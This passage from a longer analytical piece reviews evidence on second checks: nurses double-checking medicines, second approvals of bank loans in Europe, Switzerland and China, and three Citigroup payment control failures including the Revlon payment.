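Most of the research is no stronger. Alsulami and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2010 and found 16 articles on double-checking, only three of them quantitative. Most of the others asked nurses whether they thought double-checking reduced errors. The only randomised trial on real wards was the 1992 trial. The reviewers found too little evidence to support or refute the practice.

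Koyama and colleagues searched again in October 2018 and found 13 studies. Six measured only adherence, and seven compared errors with and without a double check. The reviewers rated only two of those seven as good: the simulation by Douglass and colleagues with insulin and midazolam, and a Finnish study in which observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses to 122 adults. The nurses double-checked 81% of the doses.

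The Finnish study found a much larger benefit than the Sydney one, with an odds ratio of 0.44 (0.27 to 0.72). But it was designed to identify many factors associated with errors, not to test double-checking, and its nurses weren't randomised to check alone or in pairs. It is also unclear how the nurses did the checks. Koyama and colleagues write that the study described them as independent, while Westbrook and colleagues write that it didn't define them.

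The weaker studies provide very little evidence. At one Australian hospital, staff reported four errors in seven months of double-checking and five in seven months of single-checking. In 12 rural American hospitals, nine of the ten errors reached the patient when nurses double-checked, compared with 16 of 23 when one nurse checked and four of 12 when nurses scanned a barcode. These figures cover only 45 errors and don't show how often errors occurred under each system, so they are weak evidence in favour of barcodes.

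Koyama and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to recommend how, when or whether hospitals should double-check. ISMP, which recommends independent checks for a few medicines, argued in a September 2019 reply, reprinted by PSQH, that weak studies are no reason to abandon checks that hospitals use judiciously.

ISMP says all seven comparative studies found fewer errors with double-checking. If double-checking made no difference, seven independent studies would all favour the same method only about one time in 64. But the studies could share a bias, and the insulin trial's way of counting errors did favour double-checking. ISMP's count is also generous, because the rural hospitals' figures don't show a reduction, and Westbrook and colleagues, who discuss the same seven studies, say three of them found no evidence of an effect.

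ISMP is more persuasive when it argues that researchers have rarely tested what it recommends. By its count, only two of the studies limited double-checking to the most dangerous medicines, and most didn't distinguish independent checks from primed ones. If a hospital makes nurses double-check every tablet, the number of checks may make them superficial. Its results would be weak evidence about a hospital that requires careful checks of a few drugs. ISMP also reasonably objects to applying the average rate of harm from medication errors to drugs that cause far more harm than average.

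The review goes too far in saying that the evidence generally shows an absence of effectiveness in reducing errors and harm, because none of the studies it covered measured harm. But the lack of good studies also weakens ISMP's case, since there is little evidence that selective independent checks reduce errors on wards. The 2026 simulation has since given ISMP some support, at least for experienced nurses. It is harder to say whether a hospital can get nurses to check independently at all, because nurses working under a detailed policy in Sydney did so only 1% of the time.

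### How a check becomes a signature

Nurses sometimes double-check superficially even though they believe in the practice. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* (Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer, 2018) surveyed 274 nurses at three Swiss hospitals. Of these, 94% were convinced of the benefits of double-checking as their unit practised it, and only 7% thought there were too many checks. Yet 28% said the check was often a superficial routine, and 45% said two people sometimes made the same mistake.

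Most of the nurses (83%) also believed that they themselves detected every important inconsistency, although nurses checking alone in the 2026 simulation missed a third of the planted errors. Fifteen percent said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, while 30% said some of their colleagues did.

One cause of poor checking is that nobody is free to help. *Nurses' knowledge about the double-checking process for medicines administration* reports a survey at a British children's hospital, where 48 of 119 nurses responded. According to a 2026 review of 14 studies of adherence by Zhao and colleagues, 85% of the respondents saw interruptions as a barrier, 83% blamed staff shortages and workload, and 65% said that a second nurse was often unavailable. The checks themselves cause some of the interruptions, since a third of the Swiss nurses said that being called to check for a colleague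 distracted them from their own work.

These pressures favour primed checks over both alternatives. Skipping the check leaves a gap in the record, while an independent check keeps a busy colleague away from her own patients for longer. In a primed check, the first nurse says what is in the syringe and the second agrees, so they get the signature quickly.

Training did not make second checks more common in a neonatal intensive care unit in Malaysia. Observers covertly watched nurses before and after the unit introduced a new standard procedure, along with feedback, lectures and posters. A second nurse checked the calculation for 79.3% of doses before the programme and 4.7% after it. Several other steps improved, so the nurses hadn't ignored the training. The researchers thought second checks fell mainly because colleagues were often unavailable and nurses were reluctant to interrupt those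 who were busy.

Trust has a similar effect. In an Australian study that Zhao and colleagues review, nurses said they were more likely to double-check when they trusted the other nurse less, and that they often didn't check the identity of patients they knew. This fits the laboratory finding that people check less after a partner has proved reliable.

Differences in rank make it harder to ask for a check or to object to one. Junior nurses in New Zealand hesitated to ask senior colleagues because they worried about annoying them or seeming to question their expertise. Graduate nurses in Australia checked less when they saw senior nurses skipping checks. Armitage (2008) interviewed hospital staff for *Double checking medicines* and identified four main problems: deference to authority, reduced responsibility, automatic processing and lack of time.

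A second nurse can make matters worse. PSQH describes a case from the simulation by Douglass and colleagues in which the first nurse suspected an error, but a more experienced colleague talked her out of acting on it. She might have stopped if she had been checking alone. Calculations that treat a second check only as another chance to catch errors leave out this possibility.

Among the Swiss nurses, 49% agreed that a double check means sharing responsibility, and 95% found it reassuring to know that a colleague would check the dangerous drugs they had prepared. That reassurance may be valuable to people who handle toxic drugs every day. It may also reflect diffusion of responsibility, since a reassured nurse has less reason to look again, but the survey can't distinguish between these possibilities.

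Nurses also disagree about what they are supposed to check. In Switzerland, 61% said the main purpose was to prevent errors in preparing medicines and 51% said it was to detect prescribing errors, so some agreed with both. A nurse who thinks her job is to compare the syringe with the order has no reason to ask whether the order is right. At the British children's hospital, 35 nurses defined double-checking, and only one definition matched the hospital's policy. More than half of the respondents said they had no formal training in it.

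Some nurses skip checks because they judge the risk to be low. Dutch nurses said they were more likely to seek a check for a dangerous drug, a difficult calculation or a patient with complex needs. If they judge risk well, skipping the other checks does little harm. But their judgement can't help with errors in doses that look routine, such as a familiar drug in an unfamiliar strength.

Hospitals can increase how many checks are documented. An American rehabilitation unit gave nurses stickers to sign and attach to the patient's chart, and documented double checks of insulin rose from 35% to 72% in about four weeks. A large Chinese hospital reported 100% adherence, based on inspections and nursing records. Neither figure measures whether the second nurse worked independently, and the Sydney study suggests that most second nurses probably didn't.

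A radiology service at an American children's hospital had more success with a two-person check of infusion pumps. It built the check into the pause that staff already took before each procedure, revised its records to match, and gave staff regular feedback. Adherence rose from zero to 90%, and the checks caught four programming errors before they reached a patient. Nobody knows whether one person checking twice would have caught them too. But the service had made a colleague available when the check was due, which the Malaysian unit could not do through lectures.

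### What English hospitals require

Double-checking policies differ widely even within one health service. Halligan, Shamsan, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines*, sent freedom of information requests for the policies of 118 English acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run general hospitals. They received documents from 94 and could analyse 82.

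| Medicines that must be double-checked | Share of 82 policies |
|---|---|
| At least some controlled drugs, such as opioids | 100% |
| Medicines that need a complex calculation | 78% |
| Medicines for children | 78% |
| Intravenous medicines | 77% |
| Chemotherapy or other cytotoxic drugs | 59% |
| Intravenous fluids | 38% |

Few of the policies that mentioned complex calculations defined the term. Some policies let patients act as the second checker for their own insulin injections, while others required a second professional for every form of insulin.

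Halligan and colleagues suggest that the rules grew piecemeal, as each hospital added a medicine to its list after an error involving it. If so, the lists reflect local accidents rather than evidence about which checks work. Rules are much easier to add than to remove, because nobody wants to argue against a precaution after an accident, and whoever removes one might be blamed for the next accident.

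Controlled drugs are a partial exception, because hospitals double-check them to stop staff from stealing them as well as to catch errors.

Only 63% of the policies said that the check must be independent, and 26% explained how to do that or why it mattered. The researchers suggest that practice may depart from policy because the policies are vague. Clearer wording might help a little, but the Sydney policy was clear and nurses there still primed each other.

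The researchers also surveyed medication safety officers, the staff responsible for learning from medication errors in each trust. Of the 48 who replied, 4% said that checking always followed policy, 29% said most of the time and 33% some of the time. One described nurses asking "can you check this morphine?" rather than "what is this?" These officers rarely watch nurses check medicines and only 39% of those invited responded, so the percentages are rough impressions. They may also be too favourable, because observers rarely see an independent check.

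### A British trial of single checking

The British research programme behind the SAM-I protocol aims to find out what happens when hospitals stop most double checks. The five-year programme began in January 2025, and its stages are interviews, observations of current practice, the design of a safer single check, a feasibility study and finally a trial (Halligan, 2025).

*SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (Fylan, Lawton and colleagues, 2026) describes the feasibility study, in which six clinical services in three trusts will change their policies so that one nurse checks most medicines. The services will also remove the second signature from their electronic systems. Nurses will receive training in checking safely alone. Newly qualified and agency nurses can ask a colleague about a specific difficulty, such as a complicated calculation, without repeating the whole check together. This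 resembles the optional checks in Sydney, where nurses decided when they needed help.

Research nurses will observe between 180 and 540 doses before the change and the same number afterwards. They will compare each dose with the patient's chart, which avoids the main weakness of Konwinski and colleagues' study. But the researchers will not randomise, and they don't plan to test whether error rates differ.

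The full trial that follows will use a cluster waitlist design, in which groups such as wards, rather than individual patients, switch to single-checking at different times. Groups still waiting to switch will serve as the comparison. According to the University of Hertfordshire, the trial will test whether stopping double checks reduces costs without increasing harm to patients.

The researchers plan a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether single-checking is worse than double-checking by more than a margin they set in advance. Suppose 20% of doses have an error under double-checking. With a margin of 5 percentage points, the trial would need about 1,000 doses in each group, but single-checking could pass even if its true error rate were somewhat higher, as long as the trial ruled out an increase of more than a quarter. With a margin of 2 points, the trial would need about 6,300 doses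 in each group. Both numbers would have to be larger in practice because doses given on the same ward resemble one another.

Besides removing the second checker, the change will give wards better access to reference tools, fewer interruptions where possible, regular feedback on errors and a staff member who champions the new approach. If errors don't rise, a hospital shouldn't assume that it could get the same result by removing the second checker alone. The feasibility study also excludes cancer wards, which handle some of the drugs for which the case for a second check is strongest.

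The trial will compare this package with double-checking as British nurses actually do it, which is probably primed most of the time. That is the right comparison for a hospital deciding whether to keep its current policy, but it won't show whether independent checks would do better, because few nurses in either group are likely to perform them.

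## Second approval of bank loans

Researchers can study second approvals at banks from existing records, whereas in hospitals they usually have to plant errors or follow staff on their rounds. Bank records show who approved each loan and, within a few years, whether the borrower kept up the payments, but not whether the applicants who were refused would have repaid.

In one study of such records, mortgage defaults at a large European bank fell by more than half when a second employee had to approve the loan. But in another study, of Swiss banks that lend to small businesses, the second employee's changes did not measurably improve the bank's judgement of its clients.

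### A cut-off for mortgages

*Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) analysed 76,372 mortgage applications that the European bank received between February 2008 and September 2011. A loan officer entered the applicant's income, debts and other details, and the bank's software produced a credit rating from 1 (best) to 12 (worst) and a loan-to-value ratio, which is the loan as a share of the home's value. The loan officer could grant most loans alone. For riskier combinations of rating and loan-to-value ratio, a credit officer (called a risk manager at this bank) read the documents and made the final decision. The credit officers all worked in one city and never spoke to applicants.

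The bank sent its riskier applications to credit officers, so a simple comparison of default rates is unfair to them. Of the loans they approved, 3.18% defaulted within two years, compared with 2.81% of the loans that loan officers granted alone, but the difference in risk should have made the gap much larger. Berg used two methods to make the comparison fairer.

One method is a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases on either side of a cut-off. From May 2009, a mortgage for 90 to 100% of the home's value needed a credit officer's approval if the applicant's rating was 6 or worse, but not if it was 5. Applicants rated 5 and 6 should be fairly similar, with those rated 6 slightly riskier. If those rated 6 default less often, the extra approval is the most likely reason.

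The other is a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between groups. Before May 2009, the bank required a second approval only when the loan exceeded the home's value. It then extended the rule to ratings 6 to 8 for loans of 90 to 100% of the home's value, and to rating 8 for loans of 72 to 90%. Any general fall in defaults as the economy recovered can't explain a larger fall among the applicants the new rule covered.

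The default rates for loans of 90 to 100% of the home's value show both comparisons:

| Rating | Second approval | Defaults before May 2009 | Defaults from May 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | Never | 5.26% | 3.42% | −35% |
| 5 | Never | 9.36% | 4.36% | −53% |
| 6 | From May 2009 | 14.15% | 2.54% | −82% |
| 7 | From May 2009 | 17.44% | 3.46% | −80% |
| 8 | From May 2009 | 15.97% | 4.84% | −70% |

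Before the change, borrowers rated 6 defaulted about 50% more often than borrowers rated 5, but afterwards they defaulted less often. If the default rate at rating 6 had fallen only as much as it did at rating 5, it would have been about 6.6%. The actual rate was roughly 60% lower.

Berg's full analysis, which includes the other groups of loans, gives similar results. The odds of default fell by 59% in the difference-in-differences analysis and by 66% in the regression discontinuity analysis. A rough calculation from his test statistics gives 95% confidence intervals of 39% to 72% for the first estimate and 21% to 85% for the second. *Playing the Devil's Advocate* (Berg 2015), the version published in the *Review of Financial Studies*, also reports a reduction of more than 50%. The effect is clear, but it could be much smaller than the headline figure.

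Each method has a weakness. Ratings are whole numbers, so the main comparison at the cut-off uses only ratings 4 and 5 on one side and 6 and 7 on the other, and a 5 is not as close to a 6 as the method ideally requires. Loan officers could change what they had entered to avoid a review. If they did this for their worst applicants, loans just outside the rule would default more often even if the credit officers' reviews had no effect. When Berg used the loan officers' first entries instead, the estimated fall in defaults shrank from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points, and the smaller estimate is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

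The comparison over time would be misleading if the bank had changed something else in May 2009 that affected the same applicants. Such a change would explain the difference between ratings 5 and 6 in the later period only if it also began at that rating, and staff told Berg that the bank used the cut-off for nothing else. The two methods give similar results even though they could fail for different reasons, so together they are the best evidence that a second approval can improve decisions at a real institution.

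### Refusing bad loans or discouraging them

The credit officers accepted about 80% of the applications that reached them. If they halved the default rate through refusals alone, they must have been very good at choosing whom to refuse. Suppose five of every 100 applicants would default without a review. The credit officers approve 80, of whom two default (2.5%). The other three must be among the 20 they refused, so 15% of the refused applicants would have defaulted, six times the rate among those approved.

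A credit officer can find problems in a loan application without meeting the applicant. Berg describes a couple who wanted to buy an old house but had set aside no money for the repairs it plainly needed, and an applicant whose rental income appeared twice in the file. A loan officer who earns more by lending more has little reason to look for such problems.

A review can also prevent bad loans without the reviewer rejecting any. In slides for a talk in May 2014, Berg compares credit officers to the devil's advocate, who argued against candidates for sainthood in the Catholic Church. The devil's advocate knew no more than anyone else but had different incentives. Candidates rarely failed, because his presence led people to propose suitable ones. Similarly, a loan officer who knows he will have to defend his applications may drop a weak one before anyone else sees it.

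The bank's figures are consistent with this. It granted 43% of the applications that needed no review and 28% of those that did. If reviewers had refused a fifth of the applications and nothing else had differed, the rate would have fallen only from 43% to 34%. Loan officers may have caused some of the remaining gap by dropping applications, but applicants may also have gone to another bank while they waited, and riskier applicants may behave differently in other ways. So an approval rate of 80% could mean that a reviewer barely reads the files, or that her colleagues have learned not to send her bad ones.

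Berg explains his result with a theory from Dewatripont and Tirole's *Advocates* (1999). When a bank asks one employee to look for reasons both to grant a loan and to refuse it, and rewards him according to the decision, he has little reason to keep looking after he finds a good reason to lend. Finding an equally good reason to refuse would leave him no better off than if he had found nothing. Two employees with opposite goals each gain by making their own side of the case as strong as possible. At Berg's bank, loan officers earned more by lending more, while credit officers received a fixed salary and took the blame for defaults.

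The reviews might have reduced defaults because the credit officers were more expert than the loan officers. Berg argues against this because reviews reduced defaults about as much for experienced loan officers as for inexperienced ones. But his estimates are too imprecise to rule out an effect more than twice as strong for either group as for the other. A loan officer's experience is also a poor measure of how much more a credit officer knows.

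### Inflated ratings at Swiss banks

Swiss loan officers responded to reviews less helpfully. Brown and colleagues analysed 10,568 ratings of 3,661 small businesses, from 1 (worst) to 8 (best). Software calculated each rating from the business's accounts and the loan officer's answers to seven questions about the quality of its management and its business outlook. Loan officers could override the result if they gave a written reason. The banks required a credit officer's approval for 77% of the ratings.

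Brown and colleagues found no sign that loan officers put less thought into a rating when someone else had the final say. The officers were just as likely to override the software, and no likelier to answer "average" to everything. But they proposed ratings that were 0.20 notches higher on average, as if they had raised one rating in five by a full notch.

Credit officers lowered the ratings they reviewed by an average of 0.12 notches, a little more than half of the inflation. But they targeted their corrections poorly, taking back only about an eighth of a notch for each extra notch a loan officer added. They reversed about one in six overrides and hardly any of the optimism in the seven answers. Credit officers can easily notice an override with a written explanation, but it is much harder for someone who has never met the client to dispute that its management is above average.

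Experienced loan officers seem to have learned this. They inflated ratings by about the same amount overall as less experienced colleagues, but did more of it through the seven questions (0.13 notches compared with 0.05) and less through overrides (0.07 compared with 0.16).

Kartik predicts roughly this in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2009). In his model, one person reports to another and gains by exaggerating, but lying also has some downside for him. The recipient expects the exaggeration and discounts it. If every loan officer adds a notch and every credit officer subtracts one, the ratings end up where they would have been if everyone had been honest. Yet no loan officer can safely stop, because the credit officer would mark down his honest rating too. People exaggerate less when the downside of lying is larger, for instance because they are more likely to get caught. The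 Swiss credit officers discounted too little to cancel the inflation, so loan officers still gained by exaggerating.

A rating is useful only if it helps to predict which clients will default. Brown and colleagues could test this at two of the banks, where 161 of 3,889 ratings preceded a default within a year. Loan officers' own judgement did help to predict default. Among financially weak clients, 12.5% of whom defaulted, those a loan officer had upgraded by a notch were about 4 percentage points less likely to default than others with similar accounts. Upgrades were about as informative when a credit officer had to approve them, but the credit officers' corrections had no visible relationship to default. Loan officers seem to have exaggerated mainly for clients who deserved a better rating, and credit officers' corrections may sometimes have removed useful information.

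There were only 161 defaults, so the researchers could have missed a modest benefit. A corrected rating can also change the outcome it is supposed to predict, because a client with a lower rating may have to borrow less or pay more.

The estimate of 0.20 notches is also less reliable than it looks, because it largely compares different banks. Three of the six banks required approval for at least 90% of ratings, and two required it for almost none. At the only bank with a substantial mix of ratings that did and did not require approval, the estimate was 0.09 notches after adjusting for loan officers' experience, and it was not statistically significant.

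### Why one bank benefited and the others didn't

Opposed incentives alone can't explain the difference, because the Swiss officers had them too. Loan officers gained by lending more, while credit officers' prospects depended on the quality of the loans. Such incentives can evidently lead employees either to argue better or to exaggerate more.

Brown and colleagues suggest that the type of information matters. Economists call facts such as income and debts hard information because they mean the same thing to everyone who reads them. Soft information, such as an impression of how well an owner runs her business, is difficult to pass on or verify. A credit officer in another city can check a mortgage applicant's income but not the competence of a small firm's manager, so she has to accept the loan officer's opinion of the manager or discount it without being able to check it.

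*How Does Organizational Form Matter?* (Liberti 2005) studied corporate loans at a foreign bank in Argentina. When a loan needed more signatures or a more senior approver, the amount of credit depended more on hard information and less on soft information. But soft information counted for more when the final approver worked in the same branch and could talk to the person who knew the client, or when the client's accounts were unreliable. Reviewers can therefore use soft information if they have access to it and a reason to rely on it.

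Under the four-eyes principle, contact with a colleague lets a reviewer learn what the colleague knows, but it also primes her, and in the bribery experiments it helped people agree on a corrupt deal. The bank Berg studied compromised by having the same credit officer always deal with the same branches, by email and telephone. She could learn which loan officers to trust without meeting their clients.

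An extra layer of management can make lending worse when soft information matters. *How Organizational Hierarchy Affects Information Production* (Skrastins and Vig, 2019) examines an Indian bank with about 2,000 branches. The bank put a more senior manager in charge of a branch once its business had exceeded a set size for eight quarters in a row. The paper compares small loans, which even the lowest level of management could approve, before and after this change, and also compares them with small loans at other branches in the same district. New lending fell by 9.9%, while delinquencies rose by 30%. The harm was smaller in states where more people reported paying bribes for banking services, which suggests that supervision is more useful where junior staff are less honest. The study tests hierarchy in general rather than a second signature on each loan, so it supports the explanation only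 indirectly.

The line between hard and soft information isn't always clear either. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) points out that bank employees have manipulated hard information too, including mortgage borrowers' debt-to-income ratios. A reviewer who sees the number but not the payslip has to rely on the person who entered it.

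The reviewers also had different powers. Berg's credit officers could refuse a loan, in which case the loan officer lost the whole deal. The Swiss credit officers decided a rating, and lowering it by a notch would often have led to worse terms rather than no loan. If loan officers drop weak applications mainly because they fear a refusal, a reviewer who can only adjust a rating will deter far fewer weak applications.

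Finally, the studies measured different things. Berg measured defaults among the loans the bank granted, which would fall whether credit officers refused bad applications or loan officers dropped them. Brown and colleagues tested whether the credit officers' changes helped predict default among clients who already had a rating. A reviewer could fail that test and still be useful, because clients whom loan officers never put forward don't appear in the data. Both results could be correct, even at the same bank.

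### Two bankers who don't know each other

A mid-sized state-owned bank in China separates its two bankers much more strictly. It assigns each small-business application at random to a loan officer at the nearest branch, who usually visits the firm and writes a report with an overall recommendation. The bank then sends the report to a randomly chosen credit officer at headquarters, who decides whether to lend and on what terms. Neither banker knows who the other is, so they can't do each other favours or retaliate for past disputes.

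The credit officers' decisions were usually predictable. Researchers ranked 1,436 applications by how likely approval was, given the contents of the file and the loan officer's recommendation. The credit officers refused every application in the bottom three tenths and approved every one in the top tenth. They approved three applications in the fourth tenth and refused 33 in the tenths above it, so 36 decisions, about 2.5% of the total, were unexpected. This suggests that the credit officers seldom changed the outcome, though 2.5% is not quite the rate at which they overruled the loan officer, since the file contained other information and the recommendation was a score out of five rather than a yes or no.

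Credit officers seem to have had good reason when they did intervene. In 29 of the 33 unexpected refusals, the loan officer had recommended the firm more favorably than its file justified, compared with only about half of all applications. Firms with such recommendations were also somewhat more likely to fall behind on their payments. All three unexpectedly approved loans became overdue, but three cases are weak evidence.

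A credit officer spent about an hour and a half on each application, or about 60 hours for each decision to lend that the review changed. This overstates the time needed to change a decision, because the credit officers also set the interest rate, amount and length of the loan.

The random assignment also showed that decisions depended on who did the review. Loan officers scored each firm's environmental record, and the researchers had surveyed the bankers about how much they valued the environment. Among applications with middling prospects, a firm whose environmental score was one standard deviation higher was about 15 percentage points more likely to get its loan if the credit officer was among those who cared most about the environment, and about 5 points less likely if the credit officer was among those who cared least. A second reviewer can therefore introduce her own bias into a decision,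 even if she also corrects a colleague's.

Her own bias may also be expensive. About 10% of the loans approved by the most environmentally minded fifth of credit officers were at least 90 days overdue, compared with 1 to 3% for everyone else. Only 30 loans were that late, so a few careless officers could account for the difference.

### Tired credit officers

A reviewer's decisions may also depend on the time of day. *Quantifying the cost of decision fatigue* (Baer and Schnall, 2021) examined 26,501 decisions that 30 credit officers at a large bank made in March 2016. The requests came from customers who were having trouble repaying their loans and wanted easier terms. The officers each decided an average of 46 requests a day and approved 40% of them.

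For a typical request, the chance of approval was 36% before 11 a.m. and about 32% between noon and 2 p.m. It returned to about 36% between 3 and 5 p.m., then fell to 32–33%. An electronic system set the order of the requests, so officers couldn't save the difficult ones for a particular hour.

Baer and Schnall attribute the pattern to decision fatigue, a tendency to fall back on the easiest choice, in this case refusal, after making many decisions. This is plausible, but they couldn't see when officers took breaks, and the fall began at 11 a.m., when some officers had been at work for only an hour or two. Hunger or a wish to clear the queue before lunch might produce the same pattern.

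They estimate that the bank would have approved 569 more requests if officers had always decided as they did in the early morning. About 32 more customers would then have repaid, and the bank would have recovered an additional $509,023 that month. This amount is fragile, partly because a few large loans must account for much of it. It averages about $16,000 for each additional repaid loan, when the median balance was $3,570. It also doesn't subtract what the bank gives up by offering easier terms, and it assumes that approval made customers more likely to repay. Officers may instead have approved customers with better prospects for reasons the data don't record.

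The odds of approval varied far more between officers than between times of day. They were 17% lower at the worst time of day than in the early morning, but one officer's odds of approving a comparable request were nearly ten times those of a colleague of the same seniority.

If Baer and Schnall are right about the cause, tired reviewers would tend towards whichever answer takes less effort. These credit officers could finish fastest by refusing, so fatigue would lead to false rejections. In a hospital it would lead to false approvals, because a busy nurse can finish a double check fastest by agreeing.

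### Good loans lost to refusal

A second veto stops good loans as well as bad ones, as it would with any decision that needs two approvals. In the earlier example based on Berg's bank, the credit officers refused 20 applicants to avoid three defaults. The other 17 would have kept up their payments for at least two years.

Refusing all 20 loans to avoid three defaults could still be worthwhile. The bank expected to recover about 69% of the value of these loans after a default, so three defaults would cost it about 92% of the value of one loan. It earned a margin of roughly 1% a year, so the 17 good loans would bring in about 34% of the value of one loan over two years. But the loans typically ran for ten years, and borrowers who had paid reliably for two might have gone on paying, which would make the refusals less worthwhile.

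Berg makes a similar estimate but treats a third of the applications as refused, because the bank granted a third fewer. His formula then gives a default rate of 10% among refused loans, although his text says 15%. At 10%, the 20 refusals prevent two defaults instead of three, which saves about 61% of a loan but loses about 36% in margin. The refusals would still have saved more than they cost over two years, but by less than he suggests.

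Credit officers have a reason to refuse too often, because a default reveals a mistaken approval, but nobody can see that a refused borrower would have repaid. The bank Berg studied limited this with an informal understanding that credit officers would accept a certain share of applications. That protects good applicants, but it could also push a credit officer who has refused too many applications that month to approve ones she doubts.

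How much a bank loses by refusing loans also depends on how it pays the people who propose them. *Do loan officers incentives lead to lax lending standards* found that default rates were 28% higher among loans from officers with incentive pay, and that the additional loans they made lost money on average. A strict reviewer would have cost that bank little, but the bank might have done better to change how it paid its loan officers. In experiments summarised by Brown and colleagues, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) found that loan officers screened applicants more carefully and made more profitable loans when their rewards depended on the quality of the loans as well as the number.

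A bank could estimate what its refusals cost by granting a small random sample of the loans that its credit officers had turned down, then waiting to see how many were repaid. Some would default, and the bank would lose money on them. But without such a test, stricter reviewers will always look better to a bank that counts only defaults.

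## Dual control of payments and accounts

Second checks should work well on payments, because the amount and the recipient either match the instruction or they don't. Checking this is easier, in principle, than judging whether a borrower will repay, which a credit officer may not find out for years.

Banks publish almost nothing about how often second checks catch payment errors. Outsiders mostly learn about these checks when one fails badly enough to reach a court, a regulator or a newspaper. Three such failures happened at Citigroup between 2020 and 2024.

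### How three people approved the Revlon payment

In 2020, Citibank was the agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. That August, Revlon was moving five of the lenders into a newer loan and decided to pay all the lenders the interest they had earned so far. In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit took its account of what followed almost word for word from the findings of Jesse Furman, the judge who decided the case in 2021.

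The easiest way to do this in Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, was to record the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. The interest would go out to the lenders, while the principal of about $894 million would stay in the bank, in an internal "wash account". Staff could then rebuild the loan without the five lenders.

Citibank required three people to approve a payment like this, a procedure it called "six-eye" approval. An employee of Wipro, an Indian contractor, entered the payment. His team manager, also from Wipro, checked it, and a senior Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval.

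Citibank's Flexcube software sent money out of the bank by default. To keep the principal inside, the first employee had to enter an internal wash account in three fields, PRINCIPAL, FRONT and FUND. He entered it only under PRINCIPAL. His manager thought this was correct, and so did the approver in Delaware, who noted that the principal was going to the wash account. When the manager went to release the payment, he saw a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it didn't include the amount. He was expecting the interest to leave, so he clicked yes to continue, and Citibank sent the lenders the entire principal as well.

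All three men believed that the PRINCIPAL field was enough. Citibank's manual explained that all three fields were necessary, so any of the men could have found the mistake by looking it up. But none had a reason to check, because each was confident of the answer and the label on the screen seemed to confirm it. Each was therefore almost certain to miss this error, and a fourth approver with the same training would probably have missed it too.

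They also all asked the same question, whether the principal was set to go to the wash account. Someone who compared the amount about to leave the bank with the interest Revlon had just sent would have seen a huge discrepancy, even without understanding Flexcube's fields.

The warning didn't include an amount, so it couldn't prompt that comparison. Most of Citibank's payments through Flexcube went to outsiders, and this one would have sent interest to the lenders even if the employee had filled in every field correctly. The team manager would therefore have seen the same warning either way, so he couldn't tell from it whether he had made a mistake.

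Citibank noticed the error the next day and asked for its money back. Some lenders returned it, but the managers acting for others kept about $500 million. The loan wasn't due for another three years, and Revlon's finances were so poor that the debt was trading at 20 to 30% of its face value. Furman ruled that the managers could keep the money, under a New York rule that sometimes protects creditors who receive a mistaken repayment.

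The appeals court set aside that judgment on 8 September 2022. It held that the rule didn't apply, because the managers had notice of the mistake and the lenders weren't yet entitled to repayment. The court then refused to have a larger group of judges review the decision, American Banker reported. By December, Citigroup had ended more than two years of litigation by reaching an agreement with all ten remaining lenders, according to Insurance Journal's *Citi, Revlon Lenders Reach Deal Over $500M Accidental Payment* (2022).

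### How a third employee caught an $81 trillion error

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion when it meant to send $280. Gandel and Franklin (2025) describe how this happened in the *Financial Times* article *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*. In mid-March, a check for possible sanctions violations had stopped four payments totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a back-up screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee needed to delete but didn't.

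A second official, whose job was to check the transaction, also missed the error, and the bank processed the credit at the start of the next business day. Ninety minutes after the credit appeared, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later, and no money left the bank.

Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025) and Fortune (2025) describe the same sequence of events, but both rely on the *Financial Times*, so they don't independently confirm it. Citigroup confirmed that an input error had occurred between two of its ledger accounts and that it had reversed the entry. The claim that two employees missed the error comes from an internal account of the event that the newspaper saw and from two people familiar with the event.

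The third person caught the error here but not in the Revlon case, probably because the two were checking different things. The approver in Delaware reviewed the same settings as the two people before him and shared their mistaken belief about what those settings did. The employee in 2024 was looking at account balances, where the error produced an absurd number, and could notice it without knowing about the back-up screen or its zeros.

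Checking the result catches an error only after it has happened. This worked in 2024 because the money had only moved between Citigroup's own accounts. In the Revlon case, the bank also noticed its mistake within a day, but by then the money had gone to people who had reasons to keep it. An error of $81 trillion therefore did far less damage than one of $894 million. Citigroup said its controls would also have stopped any money from leaving, which is plausible for so large a sum but might not be true of a more believable mistake.

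### Warnings that one click can dismiss

In Citigroup's third failure, software was at first the only check on a trader. In May 2024, two British regulators fined the bank's London trading firm a total of £61.6 million for the incident and the weak controls behind it. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) gives a detailed account.

On 2 May 2022, the trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. A tool for working out the individual stocks was unavailable, so the trader used the order system directly. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of the dollar value, which created a $444 billion basket of orders for 349 stocks.

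The trader then checked a field that normally shows the value of the basket. A price feed was down, so the software multiplied the 58 million units by −1 instead of the index price of $7,684.40. The field showed −58,000,000, which was the number the trader expected except for the minus sign. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them.

Next, a box appeared with 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. Most were about soft blocks, which the trader could override, but some were about hard blocks, which no trader could. The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose the first without reading the whole list. The hard blocks removed 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final box gave the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK" to confirm them.

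The trader cancelled the orders 14 minutes later, but the firm had already sold $1.4 billion of shares. An index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales, and the firm lost $48 million.

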